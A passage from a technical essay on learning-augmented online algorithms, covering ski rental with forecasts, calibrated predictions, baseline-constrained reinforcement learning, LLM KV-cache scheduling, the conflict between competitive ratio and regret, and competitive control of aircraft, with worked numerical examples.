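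The rule also does well when the forecast error is small, since its cost is never more than OPT + η. A skier who buys before a short season pays b, which is at most y = D + η, and OPT is D. A skier who rents through a long season pays D = y + η, which is less than b + η, and OPT is b. But η has no upper limit. If skis cost 10 and the forecast is 9 days, a season of 1,000 days costs this skier 1,000 instead of 10.

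### Hedging both forecasts

Kumar and colleagues hedge both instructions with a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1:

- If y is at least b, buy on day λb, rounded up.
- If y is less than b, buy on day b/λ, rounded up.

A small λ means a lot of trust in the forecast. As λ approaches 1, both buying days approach day b, so the forecast stops mattering. With b = 10 and λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 5 if the forecast is for a long season and on day 20 if it is for a short one.

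| Forecast | True season | Cost | Optimum | Ratio | Ratio if buying on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 30 days | 14 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Long | 5 days | 14 | 5 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Short | 3 days | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 30 days | 29 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The general bounds come from the same four cases. If the forecast correctly predicts a long season, the skier pays less than λb in rent and b for the skis, which is at most (1 + λ) times the optimum. If it correctly predicts a short season, the skier only rents, which is optimal. The consistency is therefore at most 1 + λ. If the forecast wrongly predicts a long season, the worst case is a season that ends on the day of purchase, when the skier has paid at most b + λb and the optimum is about λb. If it wrongly predicts a short season, the skier pays at most b/λ + b when the optimum is b. Both ratios are at most 1 + 1/λ, which is the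 robustness. For λ = 0.5, these bounds are 1.5 and 3.

Waiting until day 20 to buy helps when the forecast of a short season is only slightly wrong. If the forecast is 9 days and the season lasts 11, buying on day 10 costs 19, while renting to the end costs 11. Buying on day 10 would still be optimal after a correct forecast, however, and would never cost more than 1.9 times the optimum.

Kumar and colleagues prove a bound that covers these intermediate errors:

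ratio ≤ min{ 1 + 1/λ, 1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) × OPT) }

The factor 1/(1 − λ) comes from the case where the forecast is for a short season but the season reaches day b/λ. The forecast is then wrong by more than b/λ − b days, and the skier pays about b/λ in rent, which is 1/(1 − λ) times b/λ − b.

For λ = 0.5, the second expression is 1.5 + 2η/OPT. It reaches 2, the guarantee for ignoring the forecast, when the error is a quarter of the optimum. If skis cost 10 and the season is long, using the forecast therefore gives a better guarantee only if the error is less than about two and a half days. The expression reaches 3 when the error is three quarters of the optimum, and the fixed limit applies from there. The bound can be much too pessimistic, however. A forecast of 30 days for a season of 300 is off by 270 days but leads to the right decision, and the skier pays 14 instead of the optimal 10.

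Such a gradual decline is not guaranteed. In their September 2026 survey, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues point out that a rule can have the best possible combination of consistency and robustness and still do badly after a tiny forecast error. They give the example of one-way trading, in which a trader converts one currency into another as the rate changes.

### Why no deterministic rule has a better trade-off

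Suppose the forecast is for a very long season. A rule with a consistency of 1 + λ must eventually buy, since renting throughout would exceed that ratio if the forecast were right. If it buys on day t and the forecast is right, it pays t − 1 + b against an optimum of b, so t − 1 can be at most λb. If the season instead ends on day t, the ratio is 1 + (b − 1)/t, as it is without forecasts. This is at least 1 + (b − 1)/(λb + 1), which approaches 1 + 1/λ as b grows. Every deterministic rule with a consistency of 1 + λ therefore has a robustness of at least about 1 + 1/λ.

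When b is small, rounding to whole days allows a slightly better tradeoff. If skis cost 10, buying on day 6 after a long forecast and on day 16 after a short one gives a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 2.5.

Choosing the buying day at random improves the trade-off against an oblivious adversary. When b is large, the randomized rule of Kumar and colleagues has a consistency of λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) and a robustness of about 1/(1 − e^(−λ)). Setting λ to ln(3/2), or about 0.41, gives a robustness of 3, the same as the deterministic rule with λ = 0.5, but a consistency of 1.22 instead of 1.5.

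### The original simulation

Kumar and colleagues also tested their rules on simulated seasons. Skis cost 100, each season's length was a random whole number from 1 to 400, and the forecast was the true length plus normally distributed noise. They averaged the ratio over 10,000 trials for each level of noise. Even the deterministic rule with λ = 0.5 did better than the best randomized rule without forecasts, as long as the noise had a standard deviation of at most 200 days.

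This was an encouraging early result, but the test was easy. Three quarters of the seasons lasted at least 100 days, so buying early was usually right. A skier who ignored the forecast and always bought on day 50 would have had an average ratio of about 1.50 in the same seasons, better than the randomized rule's 1.58. The forecast errors were also unbiased, whereas an outdated model may be wrong in the same direction every time.

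### Forecasts that come with a probability

The rule above uses the same λ for every forecast, although many machine-learning models can output a confidence level for each one. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) uses this information by making the forecast a probability v that the season will last more than b days. The forecast must be calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90% of the seasons given a 90% forecast do last more than b days.

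Suppose the skier rents for k days and then buys, with k less than b. In a long season the ratio is at most 1 + k/b, and in a short one at most 1 + b/k. If the forecast is calibrated, the expected ratio is at most

1 + v × k/b + (1 − v) × b/k

This is lowest at k = b√((1 − v)/v), where it equals 1 + 2√(v(1 − v)). Renting for b days before buying gives at most 1 + v. The two are equal at v = 0.8, so the skier waits the full b days when v is 0.8 or less and buys earlier when it is higher. If skis cost 10 and the forecast is 95%, the skier buys after about 2.3 days, and the expected ratio is at most 1.44. The bound is never higher than 1.8, and Shen and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee less for every calibrated forecast.

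That figure is an average over seasons, and the ratio can be far higher in the worst case. A skier who is certain of a long season buys at once, and if the season ends almost immediately, the ratio is very large. Shen and colleagues therefore include an allowance α for calibration error, which is the largest gap between any stated probability and the observed frequency. The robustness is then 1 + √((1 + α)/α) for α below one third, and 2 above that. An allowance of 0.01 gives a robustness of about 11, and an allowance of 0.1 gives about 4.3. A designer can overstate α to get a safer rule with a worse average.

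They tested the ski-rental rule on rides from Citi Bike, New York's bicycle-sharing scheme, with paying by the minute as renting and a day pass as buying. Their rule often had a lower average ratio than the break-even rule and two other ways of using forecasts. The data did not link rides by the same person, so they had to base the day-pass decision on the length of a single ride. In a second test, on 110,204 hospital admissions, calibrated forecasts of sepsis led to shorter weighted delays than forecasts that only sorted patients into two groups.

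A forecast can also be a probability distribution over the length of the season. Kim and Fan compute the buying day with the lowest expected cost under that distribution. If that day is earlier than λb or later than b/λ, they move it to the nearest day within those limits. The robustness is 1 + 1/λ − 1/b, however wrong the distribution is.

In the earlier example with skis at 10, where 90% of seasons last 3 days and the rest last 30, buying on day 4 has the lowest expected cost, 4.0, but a worst-case ratio of 3.25. With λ = 0.5, the skier may not buy before day 5. Buying on day 5 raises the expected cost to 4.1 and lowers the worst-case ratio to 2.8. If the skier instead followed the rule of Kumar and colleagues with a single forecast, of either the most likely length (3 days) or the average length (5.7 days), they would wait until day 20 to buy, at an expected cost of 5.6. The full distribution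 is more useful here because it includes the fact that a season lasting beyond day 3 will be long, which a single-number forecast omits.

The advantage of Kim and Fan's rule depends on how season lengths are distributed. They compared randomized rules with a worst-case ratio of 1.7 and skis priced at 50. When seasons lasted either 30 or 120 days, their rule's expected cost was 4% above the best possible, compared with 24% for the better of two rules adapted from Kumar and colleagues. When every length from 1 to 100 days was equally likely, the figures were 16% and 18%.

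### Staying within reach of a trusted baseline

In many control problems, nobody can compute an offline optimum or design a good competitive algorithm, but engineers have a controller they trust. Data centres, for example, have long used simple cooling rules that keep the machines safe but waste energy. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error, may save energy but could overheat the machines while it learns.

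Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, require the learned policy to stay close to the trusted baseline's cost at all times. After every round h of every run, including the first, it must satisfy

cost so far ≤ (1 + λ) × baseline's cost so far + s × h

where s is a small allowance per round. A larger λ here gives the learned policy more freedom. If λ is 0.1, s is 0.02 and the baseline costs 1 per round, the learned policy may have cost at most 56 after 50 rounds. Earlier methods had mostly limited the cost on average or with high probability, which leaves room for an occasional disastrous run.

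The difficulty is that nobody sees what the baseline would have cost. Once the learned policy has acted differently, the system is in a different state from the one the baseline would have reached. Yang and colleagues get round this by limiting how far each action may depart from the baseline's:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The algorithm works out what the baseline would do in the current state. If the proposal is too far from that, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest action inside the current limit.
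3. It charges the departure against a running allowance, according to how much the departure could add to all later costs, and tops the allowance up for the next round. If the observed costs prove that there is more room than this, it raises the allowance further.

The allowance grows each round by at least λε + s, where ε is the lowest cost a round can have. With ε = 0.5 and the other values as before, this minimum is 0.07. If changing the cooling by one degree could add up to 2 to later costs, the first action may differ from the baseline's by at most 0.035 of a degree. After the policy copies the baseline for ten rounds, the largest difference allowed is at least 0.385 of a degree.

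The algorithm does not need to know how the system behaves in detail, and learns this as it goes. But before it starts, it must have:

- the baseline policy itself, so that it can work out the baseline's action in any state;
- the minimum cost ε, which may be zero;
- limits on how fast the costs, the system's next state and the baseline's actions can change when the state or action changes slightly (Lipschitz constants);
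- a perturbation function, which limits how far apart two slightly different states can drift if the baseline controls both from then on.

Overly cautious estimates keep the guarantee and only make the policy more conservative, but overly optimistic ones can break it. Yang and colleagues say that nobody can give this guarantee without any such knowledge of the system. The limits are plausible for temperatures and voltages, but much less so for an agent working with files, where two commands that differ by one character can have completely different effects.

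The guarantee also reduces reward in a way that learning can't fix. If the best policy differs a lot from the baseline, the algorithm keeps pulling the learned policy back towards the baseline, and the total lost reward grows in proportion to the number of runs. Regret is sublinear only when measured against the best policy that obeys the constraint. In a simulation of a data centre that shifted work to times of cleaner electricity, the method never broke its limit over 500 runs, whereas ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning sometimes did.

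### Scheduling requests to a language model

Companies that run language models have to schedule requests without knowing how much memory each one will need. A model writes its response one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and for each request it keeps a store of intermediate results, the KV cache, that grows with every token. Although the length of the prompt is known, the length of the response isn't known until it ends. If too many responses turn out long, the memory fills up, and the scheduler has to stop some requests and throw away their work.

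*Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (Chen, Ye and Zhou, 2025) assumes a forecast that each response will have between ℓ and u tokens. A cautious scheduler always reserves memory for a response of u tokens. Suppose memory holds 10 tokens and there are five requests, each with a 1-token prompt and a forecast response of 1 to 4 tokens. If every response turns out to be 1 token long, all five requests fit at once and finish after one step, for a total completion time of 5. The cautious scheduler reserves 5 tokens for each request, so it runs only two at a time, for a total of 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9.

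The better rule initially treats every response as ℓ tokens long, the lower end of the forecast, and runs as many requests at once as memory allows. When memory runs out, it stops the requests with the smallest known minimum length. It records the number of tokens each had produced as its new minimum, and gives priority to requests with shorter minimums. In the limit of large memory, its ratio grows only with the logarithm of u/ℓ. If prompts take up negligible memory and responses have between 1 and 100 tokens, the ratio is at most about 5.2, compared with at least 550 for the cautious rule. On real conversation data, the rule matched or came close to a scheduler given every length in advance.

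These ratios are relative to a scheduler that knows the lengths and runs the shortest requests first, which may not be optimal. They also hold only if the forecast range is correct, so they cover vague forecasts but not false ones. A guarantee against false forecasts requires a scheduler that performs well without a forecast.

*Competitive Non-Clairvoyant KV-Cache Scheduling for LLM Inference* (Feng, Yang and Zhang, January 2026) presents such a scheduler and proves a ratio of at most 61.92 against the true optimum for requests with equally long prompts, or 32 when memory is large. The algorithm gives every request a short time limit, stops those that haven't finished, and restarts them with a longer limit. If the limit doubles each time, a response of 100 tokens loses only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 tokens before it succeeds. The algorithm also staggers the starting times so that requests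 don't all reach their peak memory use together.

In July, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the result to prompts of any length in *General Non-Clairvoyant KV-Cache Scheduling via Regime-Aware Routing*. They showed that no single priority order can work, because favouring small requests can leave most of the memory idle while one long response runs, and favouring large requests can delay many small ones. They therefore use separate methods for requests with very large prompts, requests whose responses are no longer than their prompts, and requests with longer responses. A request with a small prompt starts in the second group and moves to the third if it is still running when its response is as long as its prompt.

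A ratio of 61.92 would allow a total of one minute to become an hour, so no company would promise it to customers. It is useful because it doesn't grow with the memory or the lengths of the responses. When requests arrive over time, the result also looks stronger than it is, because the July algorithm's constant ratio applies to the sum of finishing times, counted from when the system started. A request that arrives at minute 600 and could finish at minute 601 may finish at minute 1,202 and only double its share of the total. For the time each user actually waits, no constant ratio is possible when an adversary picks the arrivals.

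### How far the theorems reach real systems

Zhao and colleagues list eight learned systems or types of system, including caches, a job scheduler and database query planners, and none has a guarantee of consistency and robustness of its own. One, an index for looking up keys in sorted data, has proven limits on search time and space. The other seven rely on measured performance, in one case in production, sometimes with practical safeguards such as limits on how fast settings may change. Zhao and colleagues warn that their tables are examples rather than counts, and they do not estimate how often real systems have such a guarantee.

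For two of the caching systems, later researchers proved that a modified version has a consistency of 1 and bounded robustness. With room for 100 pages, this version incurs at most about 12 times as many faults as the optimum, however bad the forecasts are. Researchers can therefore sometimes add a guarantee to a system that engineers built without one. The proved rules have guarantees but were not tested in live use. Kumar and colleagues and Kim and Fan tested theirs on simulated seasons, and Shen and colleagues tested theirs on old records, where the rule's decisions could not affect what happened next.

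The survey also lists costs that the theorems leave out. Most theorems treat the forecast as free. If a forecast costs 1 and the optimal cost is 10, the forecast adds 0.1 to the ratio, enough to raise the skier's ratio from 1.4 to 1.5. Guarantees for separate components also don't simply combine. A component may do nearly as well as possible on the input it receives after an earlier component has made that input far more costly to handle than necessary. Zhao and colleagues found no guarantee that holds without further assumptions when a particular language model is the forecaster.

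### Choosing λ before the forecast has proved itself

The skier must choose λ before knowing how accurate the forecast is, though the best choice depends on that accuracy. Suppose skis cost 10 and the forecast is for a long season. Compared with buying on day 10, buying on day 5 saves 5 if the forecast is right and costs 9 more if the season ends on day 5. If those are the only two possibilities, buying early saves money on average only if the forecast is right more than 9 times in 14, or about 64% of the time.

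One reply is that a designer can set λ from the worst-case ratio they can accept, rather than from an estimate of the forecast's accuracy. If they can accept a ratio of R, they can set λ = 1/(R − 1) and take whatever benefit the forecast brings. This seems the right way to use the rule for a single decision, though the difficulty is then in choosing R.

If the decision recurs, the agent can learn how far to trust the forecasts. Suppose Hedge chooses each season among ten values of λ between 0.5 and 1. After each season, the skier can work out what every value would have cost. No cost exceeds 29, so over 10,000 seasons the average regret against the best of the ten is at most about 0.31 per season. All ten values have a robustness of 2.9 or less, so the skier keeps that protection in each season while learning. Calibration serves a similar purpose, but someone has to check it on past data,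 and it can fail when the source of the seasons changes. According to Kim and Fan, Cui and Dinitz have an algorithm whose expected additive loss stays bounded even though it never learns how far the forecast distribution is from the truth. None of these methods makes a forecast about an unfamiliar, one-off situation trustworthy, and λ can only limit the damage if that forecast is wrong.

### Where the fallback comes from

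All the robustness in these rules comes from the part that doesn't depend on the forecast. For the skier, that baseline is buying on day b, which is safe, and for a data centre it is the old controller, which works. Without such a baseline, neither tuning λ nor following the forecast only half the time can make a rule robust. If following the forecast can lead to a ratio of 1,000 to the optimum, tossing a coin to decide whether to follow it still leaves an expected ratio of at least 500.

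Defenders can answer that the baseline only has to be tolerable, because the forecast supplies the good performance in ordinary cases. Round-robin scheduling, which gives every unfinished job an equal share of a processor, ignores all information about the jobs, yet its total completion time is at most twice the optimum. Kumar and colleagues give half the processor to round-robin and half to the job forecast to be shortest. This combination has a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 4.

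Research can also supply a missing baseline. Until January 2026, no known scheduler for language-model requests achieved a constant competitive ratio without forecasts. Now there is one to fall back on. But this required a new proof for one well-defined problem, and an agent with an open-ended task has no comparable theorem to rely on.

A good baseline helps only if the agent can still switch to it. Round-robin can share a processor with another method because, in the model of Kumar and colleagues, pausing a job and resuming it later carries no penalty. By contrast, a cache that has followed a bad forecast holds different pages from those the safe rule would have kept, and each page it must fetch to switch over adds a fault.

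## Switching costs and the conflict between ratio and regret

If switching actions had no cost and an agent saw each action's cost before choosing, it could take the lowest-cost action every time and match the offline optimum. A movement cost rules this out, because the agent may make a move that looks worthwhile now and have to undo it in the next round. It also makes it harder for one agent to achieve both a constant competitive ratio and sublinear regret. Whether an agent can do so depends on details of how researchers define the two measures.

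### Paying to run and paying to move

The standard model for this question is smoothed online convex optimization. In each round t the agent chooses a position xₜ, and over all rounds it pays

total cost = Σ [cₜ(xₜ) + |xₜ − xₜ₋₁|]

The first term is the running cost, which can change every round but must be convex, meaning its graph is a straight line or a single bowl. The second term is the movement cost. According to *Online Convex Optimization and Predictive Control in Dynamic Environments* (Sun, 2021), the model was first proposed for managing power in data centres. There the position is the number of servers switched on, the running cost covers electricity and delays to users, and the movement cost covers the wear from reconfiguring the servers. The model resembles a metrical task system, except that the positions form a continuum and the running costs must be convex.

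Andrew, Barman and colleagues proved in *A Tale of Two Metrics* (2015) that no algorithm for this problem, randomized or not, can have both sublinear regret and a competitive ratio that stays constant as the number of rounds grows. For example, online gradient descent, which takes a small step downhill after each round, has regret of order √T even with switching costs included, but its competitive ratio is unbounded. Lazy Capacity Provisioning, an algorithm for data centres, has a competitive ratio of 3 but linear regret.

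### A two-cost example

Suppose the position can be anything from 0 to 1. The running cost is 0.5 + 8x in odd rounds and 0.5 + 8(1 − x) in even rounds. At any fixed position the two costs add up to 9, so every fixed choice costs 4.5 a round on average. An agent that stays halfway also has a cost of 4.5 a round and has no regret, apart from the cost of getting there. An agent that moves to 0 for every odd round and to 1 for every even round has a running cost of 0.5 and a movement cost of at most 1, for a total of at most 1.5 a round. The agent with no regret has three times the cost of this moving optimum.

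An agent that sees each cost before choosing could copy the optimum here. The difficulty is that research on regret usually makes the agent choose first, while research on competitive ratios usually lets it see the cost first. Andrew and colleagues score the same sequence of positions both ways:

| Behaviour | Cost per round if scored on the next cost | Cost per round if scored on the cost just seen |
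|---|---|---|
| Stay halfway | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Move to the best position for the cost just seen | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Move to the best position for the next cost | 1.5 | 9.5 |

Whatever the agent does, its running costs in the two columns add up to about 9 a round, because each position has one cost of each kind. Sublinear regret requires the first column to average no more than about 4.5, so the second must average at least about 4.5, which is three times the optimum. Replacing the 8 with 80 raises this factor from 3 to 27, and larger values raise it without limit. Even an agent that knew the whole sequence in advance would face the same conflict, because it comes from how the agent is scored.

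### Which differences cause the conflict

Andrew and colleagues list four differences between the usual versions of the two measures:

- whether the agent sees the current cost before choosing;
- whether its movements count towards its cost;
- whether the comparison is a difference or a ratio;
- whether the comparator is static or dynamic.

"A Tale of Two Metrics" concludes that the timing of when the agent sees each cost and the choice of comparator each create a conflict between competitive ratio and regret. The conflict remains even if regret includes movement costs, or if the gap from the dynamic optimum is measured as a difference instead of a ratio.

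The alternating example establishes the part about timing when the two measures differ in whether the agent sees the cost before choosing. If the agent must choose before seeing the cost under both measures, it cannot achieve a constant ratio, whatever its regret. The adversary can calculate the agent's average position and choose whichever of the two costs is higher there. The agent's cost is then at least 4.5 per round, while the optimum's is still at most 1.5.

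In the most interesting case, the agent sees each cost before acting and both measures count movement, so they differ only in the comparator. Let the running cost be either x/2 or (1 − x)/2. The adversary divides time into long stretches and starts each one with (1 − x)/2, which favours position 1. If the agent stays near 0 for 32 rounds, it incurs a cost of about 16, whereas moving to 1 and back would have cost 2. If the agent starts to move, the adversary switches to x/2 for the rest of the stretch, so the agent gains almost nothing from the move. Most of each stretch favours position 0, so the best fixed choice is to stay there. Andrew and colleagues argue that the agent must either miss too many chances to move, which ruins its competitive ratio, or incur a small unnecessary cost in a fixed share of the stretches, which makes its regret linear.

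### The Randomly Biased Greedy compromise

Andrew and colleagues also give an algorithm, Randomly Biased Greedy, that trades one measure against the other when the position is a single number. It behaves as if moving cost θ per unit instead of 1, where θ is at least 1:

1. Before the first round, draw a number r at random between −1 and 1.
2. After each round, update a work function like the one in the k-server problem, with the running costs included and movement charged at θ per unit.
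3. Move to the position where the work function plus r × θ × x is lowest.

The guarantees are

competitive ratio = (1 + θ)/min{θ, α}

regret = O(max{T/θ, θ})

Here α is the dynamic comparator's switching cost per unit of movement. The ordinary competitive ratio has α = 1, so it equals 1 + θ. A higher α puts the comparator at a disadvantage and brings it closer to a static one. For example, if both θ and α are 10, the ratio is only 1.1.

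With α = 1 and 10,000 rounds, setting θ to 1 gives a ratio of 2 but allows regret of order 10,000. Setting θ to 10 gives a ratio of 11 and regret of order 1,000, and setting it to 100 gives a ratio of 101 and regret of order 100. A designer can therefore make the average regret as small as desired with a ratio that is large but constant. For the average regret to vanish as T grows, θ must grow too, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

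In the alternating example, the random draw settles the agent's behaviour for the whole run. When θ is 4 or more, the agent follows the costs it has just seen with probability 4/θ, and otherwise stays at 0. With θ = 40, it follows them 10% of the time, its expected regret is 0.5 a round, and its expected cost is 2.8 times the optimum, well below the guaranteed bound of 41. But nine runs in ten have no regret and the rest have a regret of 5 in nearly every round, which may matter to someone who will run the system only once.

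### Achieving both guarantees

Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, reach a much more favourable result for metrical task systems. Given any algorithm with competitive ratio c, they build another that keeps the same ratio and also has low regret on every interval of time. If D is the largest distance between two of the N states, the regret on an interval of length I is at most of order

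D√(I log T) + √((D + 1) × I × log(NT))

The construction combines two algorithms unequally. Daniely and Mansour make the competitive algorithm the base and accept almost no regret against it, whereas Hedge treats its options alike and may lose a little against each. They keep a running score of how far the alternative is ahead of the base, in which older rounds count for gradually less. While the score is zero or below, all the probability stays on the base. As the alternative's lead grows, probability shifts towards it, slowly enough to limit the switching cost. With a memory of 10,000 rounds and their parameter Z at 10⁻⁸, the alternative has all the probability by the time its lead reaches about 1,700.

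To cover every interval, the construction adds one regret-minimizing algorithm for each interval length, with lengths doubling from one round up to T, and combines them with the base algorithm one after another. Low regret on every interval is a stronger property than low regret overall. If the best option changes every 1,000 rounds, an agent with low regret on every such interval has to change with it. The number of switches then grows in proportion to T, so a method that depends on infrequent switching can't work.

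In paging, the result is an algorithm with a ratio of 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) when fast memory holds k pages, or about 10.4 for k = 100. It also does nearly as well as the best fixed set of cached pages over any interval longer than about k² log(nT) requests, where n is the total number of pages and T is the total number of requests. With k = 100, 1,000 pages and a million requests, that threshold is about 200,000 requests, ignoring constants, so the second guarantee offers little protection over short periods.

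Daniely and Mansour let the agent see each loss before choosing and count its movements under both measures. The agent's cost is then the same in both, which removes the timing mismatch in the alternating example. An agent that follows the visible costs there has a cost of 1.5 per round, 3 less than the best fixed choice, so its regret is negative. Daniely and Mansour also assume a finite number of states, an oblivious adversary and a known horizon. These definitions make their result compatible with two of the theorems of Andrew and colleagues, the one in which the two measures use different timing and the one about agents that choose before seeing the loss.

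They do not explain the remaining theorem, in which the agent also sees each cost first and incurs movement costs. The running costs there are linear, so standing at position x costs the same on average as standing at 1 with probability x and at 0 otherwise. The problem is therefore a metrical task system with two states, for which a ratio of 3 is possible, and Daniely and Mansour's construction achieves sublinear regret as well. This seems to contradict the theorem. The older proof is more likely to be flawed, because it considers only agents whose regret is at least zero in every stretch. An agent that beats the fixed comparator in a few stretches can offset small losses in the others. If this reading is right, an agent can compete with both a dynamic comparator and a static one, and the remaining conflict comes from having to act before seeing the cost.

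### Protecting every round while learning

A conflict can also arise without switching costs, if the agent must perform well in every round while it learns. Harada and colleagues studied this in November 2025 for repeated stopping problems, such as selling one house after another. The offers in every round come from the same unknown distribution. In each round, the agent must do at least as well, in expectation, as a baseline rule with a known competitive ratio. Regret is again measured against the best online policy.

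How low an agent can keep its regret depends on what it sees after each round. A seller who sees only the offers made before the sale learns nothing about later ones. Waiting longer would reveal them but might do worse than the baseline. Harada and colleagues prove that in this case, keeping the per-round guarantee with high probability forces regret of order T/log T, which is barely sublinear. Ignoring constants, the average regret after a million rounds is about 7%, compared with about 0.4% for a bound of order √(T log T).

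Even if the seller sees all the offers after each round, and so can learn without risk, it has linear regret if it must match the baseline with certainty. Misleading evidence is always possible, however unlikely, so a seller that tolerates no risk of error can never safely leave a baseline that might be the better rule. The two goals are compatible only when the seller sees all the offers and the guarantee may fail with a small probability that shrinks over time.

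The method that achieves this splits the past rounds into two parts, using one to design a new policy and the other to estimate how well that policy and the baseline perform. The agent adopts the new policy only if its estimated advantage over the baseline exceeds a margin for error. Regret is then of order √(T log T). In repeated ski rental, the skier keeps an expected ratio of about 1.58 in each round, with high probability, while learning the best rule for the actual seasons. Deciding in advance how often to use the baseline does not work, because the right frequency depends on what the agent discovers.

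### Why switching costs hurt more when feedback is limited

For an agent that learns the loss of every option after each round, switching costs add little to regret. Hedge changes its probabilities only slightly each round, and Daniely and Mansour describe how to draw successive actions so that the chance of a switch equals the total probability shifted between options. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, Hedge then makes at most 107 switches on average. Its regret bound is also 107, so a cost of 1 per switch at most doubles the bound.

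Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Understand Dynamic Regret with Switching Cost for Online Decision Making*, found a similar result for a comparator that can move a total distance of at most B. An agent that chooses first and then sees the whole cost function can keep its regret to order √(TB) + √T, with or without switching costs, and no algorithm can achieve a lower order.

In 2014 Ofer Dekel and colleagues proved that under bandit feedback, where the agent sees only the loss of the action it took, a fixed cost per switch raises the lowest achievable regret from order √T to order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. To see why, suppose the losses of two options rise and fall together at random, but one is always lower by a small amount ε. An agent that stays with one option sees only the common rise and fall, and learns nothing about which option is better. It has to switch and compare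 the losses just before and after. Each comparison is noisy, so the agent needs about 1/ε² of them, and each requires a switch that incurs the fixed cost.

If the agent doesn't make those comparisons, it may stay with the worse option and lose εT. The adversary can choose ε so that the agent loses as much by making the comparisons as by skipping them, which happens when 1/ε² = εT, or ε = T^(−1/3). Either way the agent loses about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ε is 0.01 and the loss is about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 for a regret of √T. The full proof uses a more elaborate random pattern to keep the losses between 0 and 1. The batching method of Arora and colleagues achieves a loss of the same order, since it switches at most about T^(2/3) times.

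Under full feedback, then, the agent can switch less to reduce its switching costs without losing information, but under bandit feedback it must switch to learn about other actions, so switching less slows its learning.

### Choosing how many servers to run

Minghong Lin and colleagues introduced Lazy Capacity Provisioning in 2011 to decide how many servers a data centre should keep on. In each round, the algorithm finds two cheapest plans for the demand so far, one counting switching costs only when servers are turned on and the other only when they are turned off. The final server counts in these plans give a lower and an upper limit. The algorithm keeps the current number of servers if it lies between these limits and otherwise moves to the nearer one.

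Sun writes that a later algorithm reduced the competitive ratio from 3 to 2, which is the best possible when the position is a single number. Randomly Biased Greedy with θ = 1 also achieves a ratio of 2 on average.

Lin and colleagues tested their algorithm on workload records from two data centres and reported significant savings, which their theorem alone does not guarantee. If leaving every server on costs 1.5 times the optimum, an algorithm with a ratio of 3 could still cost twice as much as leaving them on, and with linear regret it could go on doing so indefinitely. Operators often run a fixed number of servers already, so they would have good reason to want a bound on regret as well.

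The ratio also depends heavily on the shape of the running cost. Sun considers movement costs of half the squared distance and running costs whose curvature is at least m. Moving to the position with the lowest running cost each round then has a ratio of at most 1 + 4/m. This bound is 2 when m is 4, because being in the wrong place adds so much running cost that the optimum has to move as well. When m is 0.01, the bound is 401. No algorithm can have a ratio below order 1/√m, which is about 10 for m = 0.01, ignoring constants. A more careful algorithm achieves this limit.

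### Controllers for aircraft and other machines

In control engineering, designs that minimize a ratio can be compared directly with designs that minimize a difference. A controller adjusts inputs such as thrust and elevator angle to keep a machine near a desired state while unknown disturbances push it away. The cost is the sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. Two classical designs are H₂ control, which minimizes expected cost under random noise, and H∞ control, which minimizes the worst-case cost for a given amount of disturbance energy.

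*Competitive Control* (Goel and Hassibi, 2021) derives the controller with the lowest competitive ratio against one that knows all the disturbances in advance. For a simplified model of a Boeing 747 in level flight, its ratio is 1.77, compared with 2.8 for the H₂ controller and up to 43.3 for the H∞ controller. Under random noise, the competitive controller performed nearly as well as H₂. Under the steady disturbance that was worst for it, it performed worse than either classical design, but its ratio stayed within 1.77. In simulations of an inverted pendulum pushed by noise with a drifting average, H₂'s control cost was about three times the competitive controller's.

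*Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control* (Sabag, Lale and Hassibi, 2022) extended the comparison to six machines and included a regret-optimal controller. Regret here means the difference in cost from the clairvoyant controller, a dynamic comparator. The ratio uses the same comparator, so the test compares ratio with difference directly. The results for a helicopter follow, with costs and regret in thousands. Costs are comparable only within a column, because the noise and the worst-case disturbance have different scales.

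| Controller | Cost under random noise | Worst-case cost | Worst-case regret | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₂ | 32 | 1,950 | 1,620 | 679 |
| H∞ | 670 | 659 | 659 | 2.67 million |
| Regret-optimal | 501 | 834 | 494 | 1.96 million |
| Ratio-optimal | 57 | 4,260 | 3,890 | 11.8 |
| Clairvoyant | 5 | 362 | 0 | 1 |

The regret-optimal controller's cost exceeds the clairvoyant controller's by about the same amount at every disturbance frequency. Where the clairvoyant cost is almost zero, that difference is an enormous multiple of it. The ratio-optimal controller stays close to the clairvoyant cost in those cases but performs worse where even the clairvoyant controller does badly. Its worst-case regret is nearly eight times that of the regret-optimal design, and under a slow oscillation it has the highest cost of the four controllers.

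A ratio of 1.96 million could arise from disturbances that hardly matter to anyone flying the helicopter. The better argument for the ratio-optimal design is that its cost under random noise is about a ninth of the regret-optimal controller's. Someone who expected slow, strong disturbances could reasonably choose the regret-optimal one. The choice matters less in some other systems. For a gas turbine, H₂, H∞ and the ratio-optimal controller all have ratios of about 3 and nearly equal costs under noise, and for any system with a single state variable, the ordinary H₂ feedback rule already has the lowest possible ratio.

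Regret against a fixed comparator can also lead to a good ratio, if the comparator is a suitable policy and not a fixed action. *Best of Both Worlds in Online Control* (2022) considers policies that choose each input from the recent disturbances. One of these closely approximates the controller with the best competitive ratio. An algorithm with low regret against the whole class therefore has low regret against that controller too, which gives

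cost ≤ (best ratio) × OPT + a term that grows more slowly than T

Most regret-minimizing controllers compete with simpler rules that set the input to a fixed linear function of the machine's current state, and these rules are not rich enough for this. The extra term also makes the guarantee weaker than a strict competitive ratio, which allows only a constant. The average extra cost per round approaches zero over a long run, but during a calm period, when the clairvoyant controller incurs almost no cost, the extra term can be most of the cost.

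## Commitments that cannot be undone and the case for asking for help

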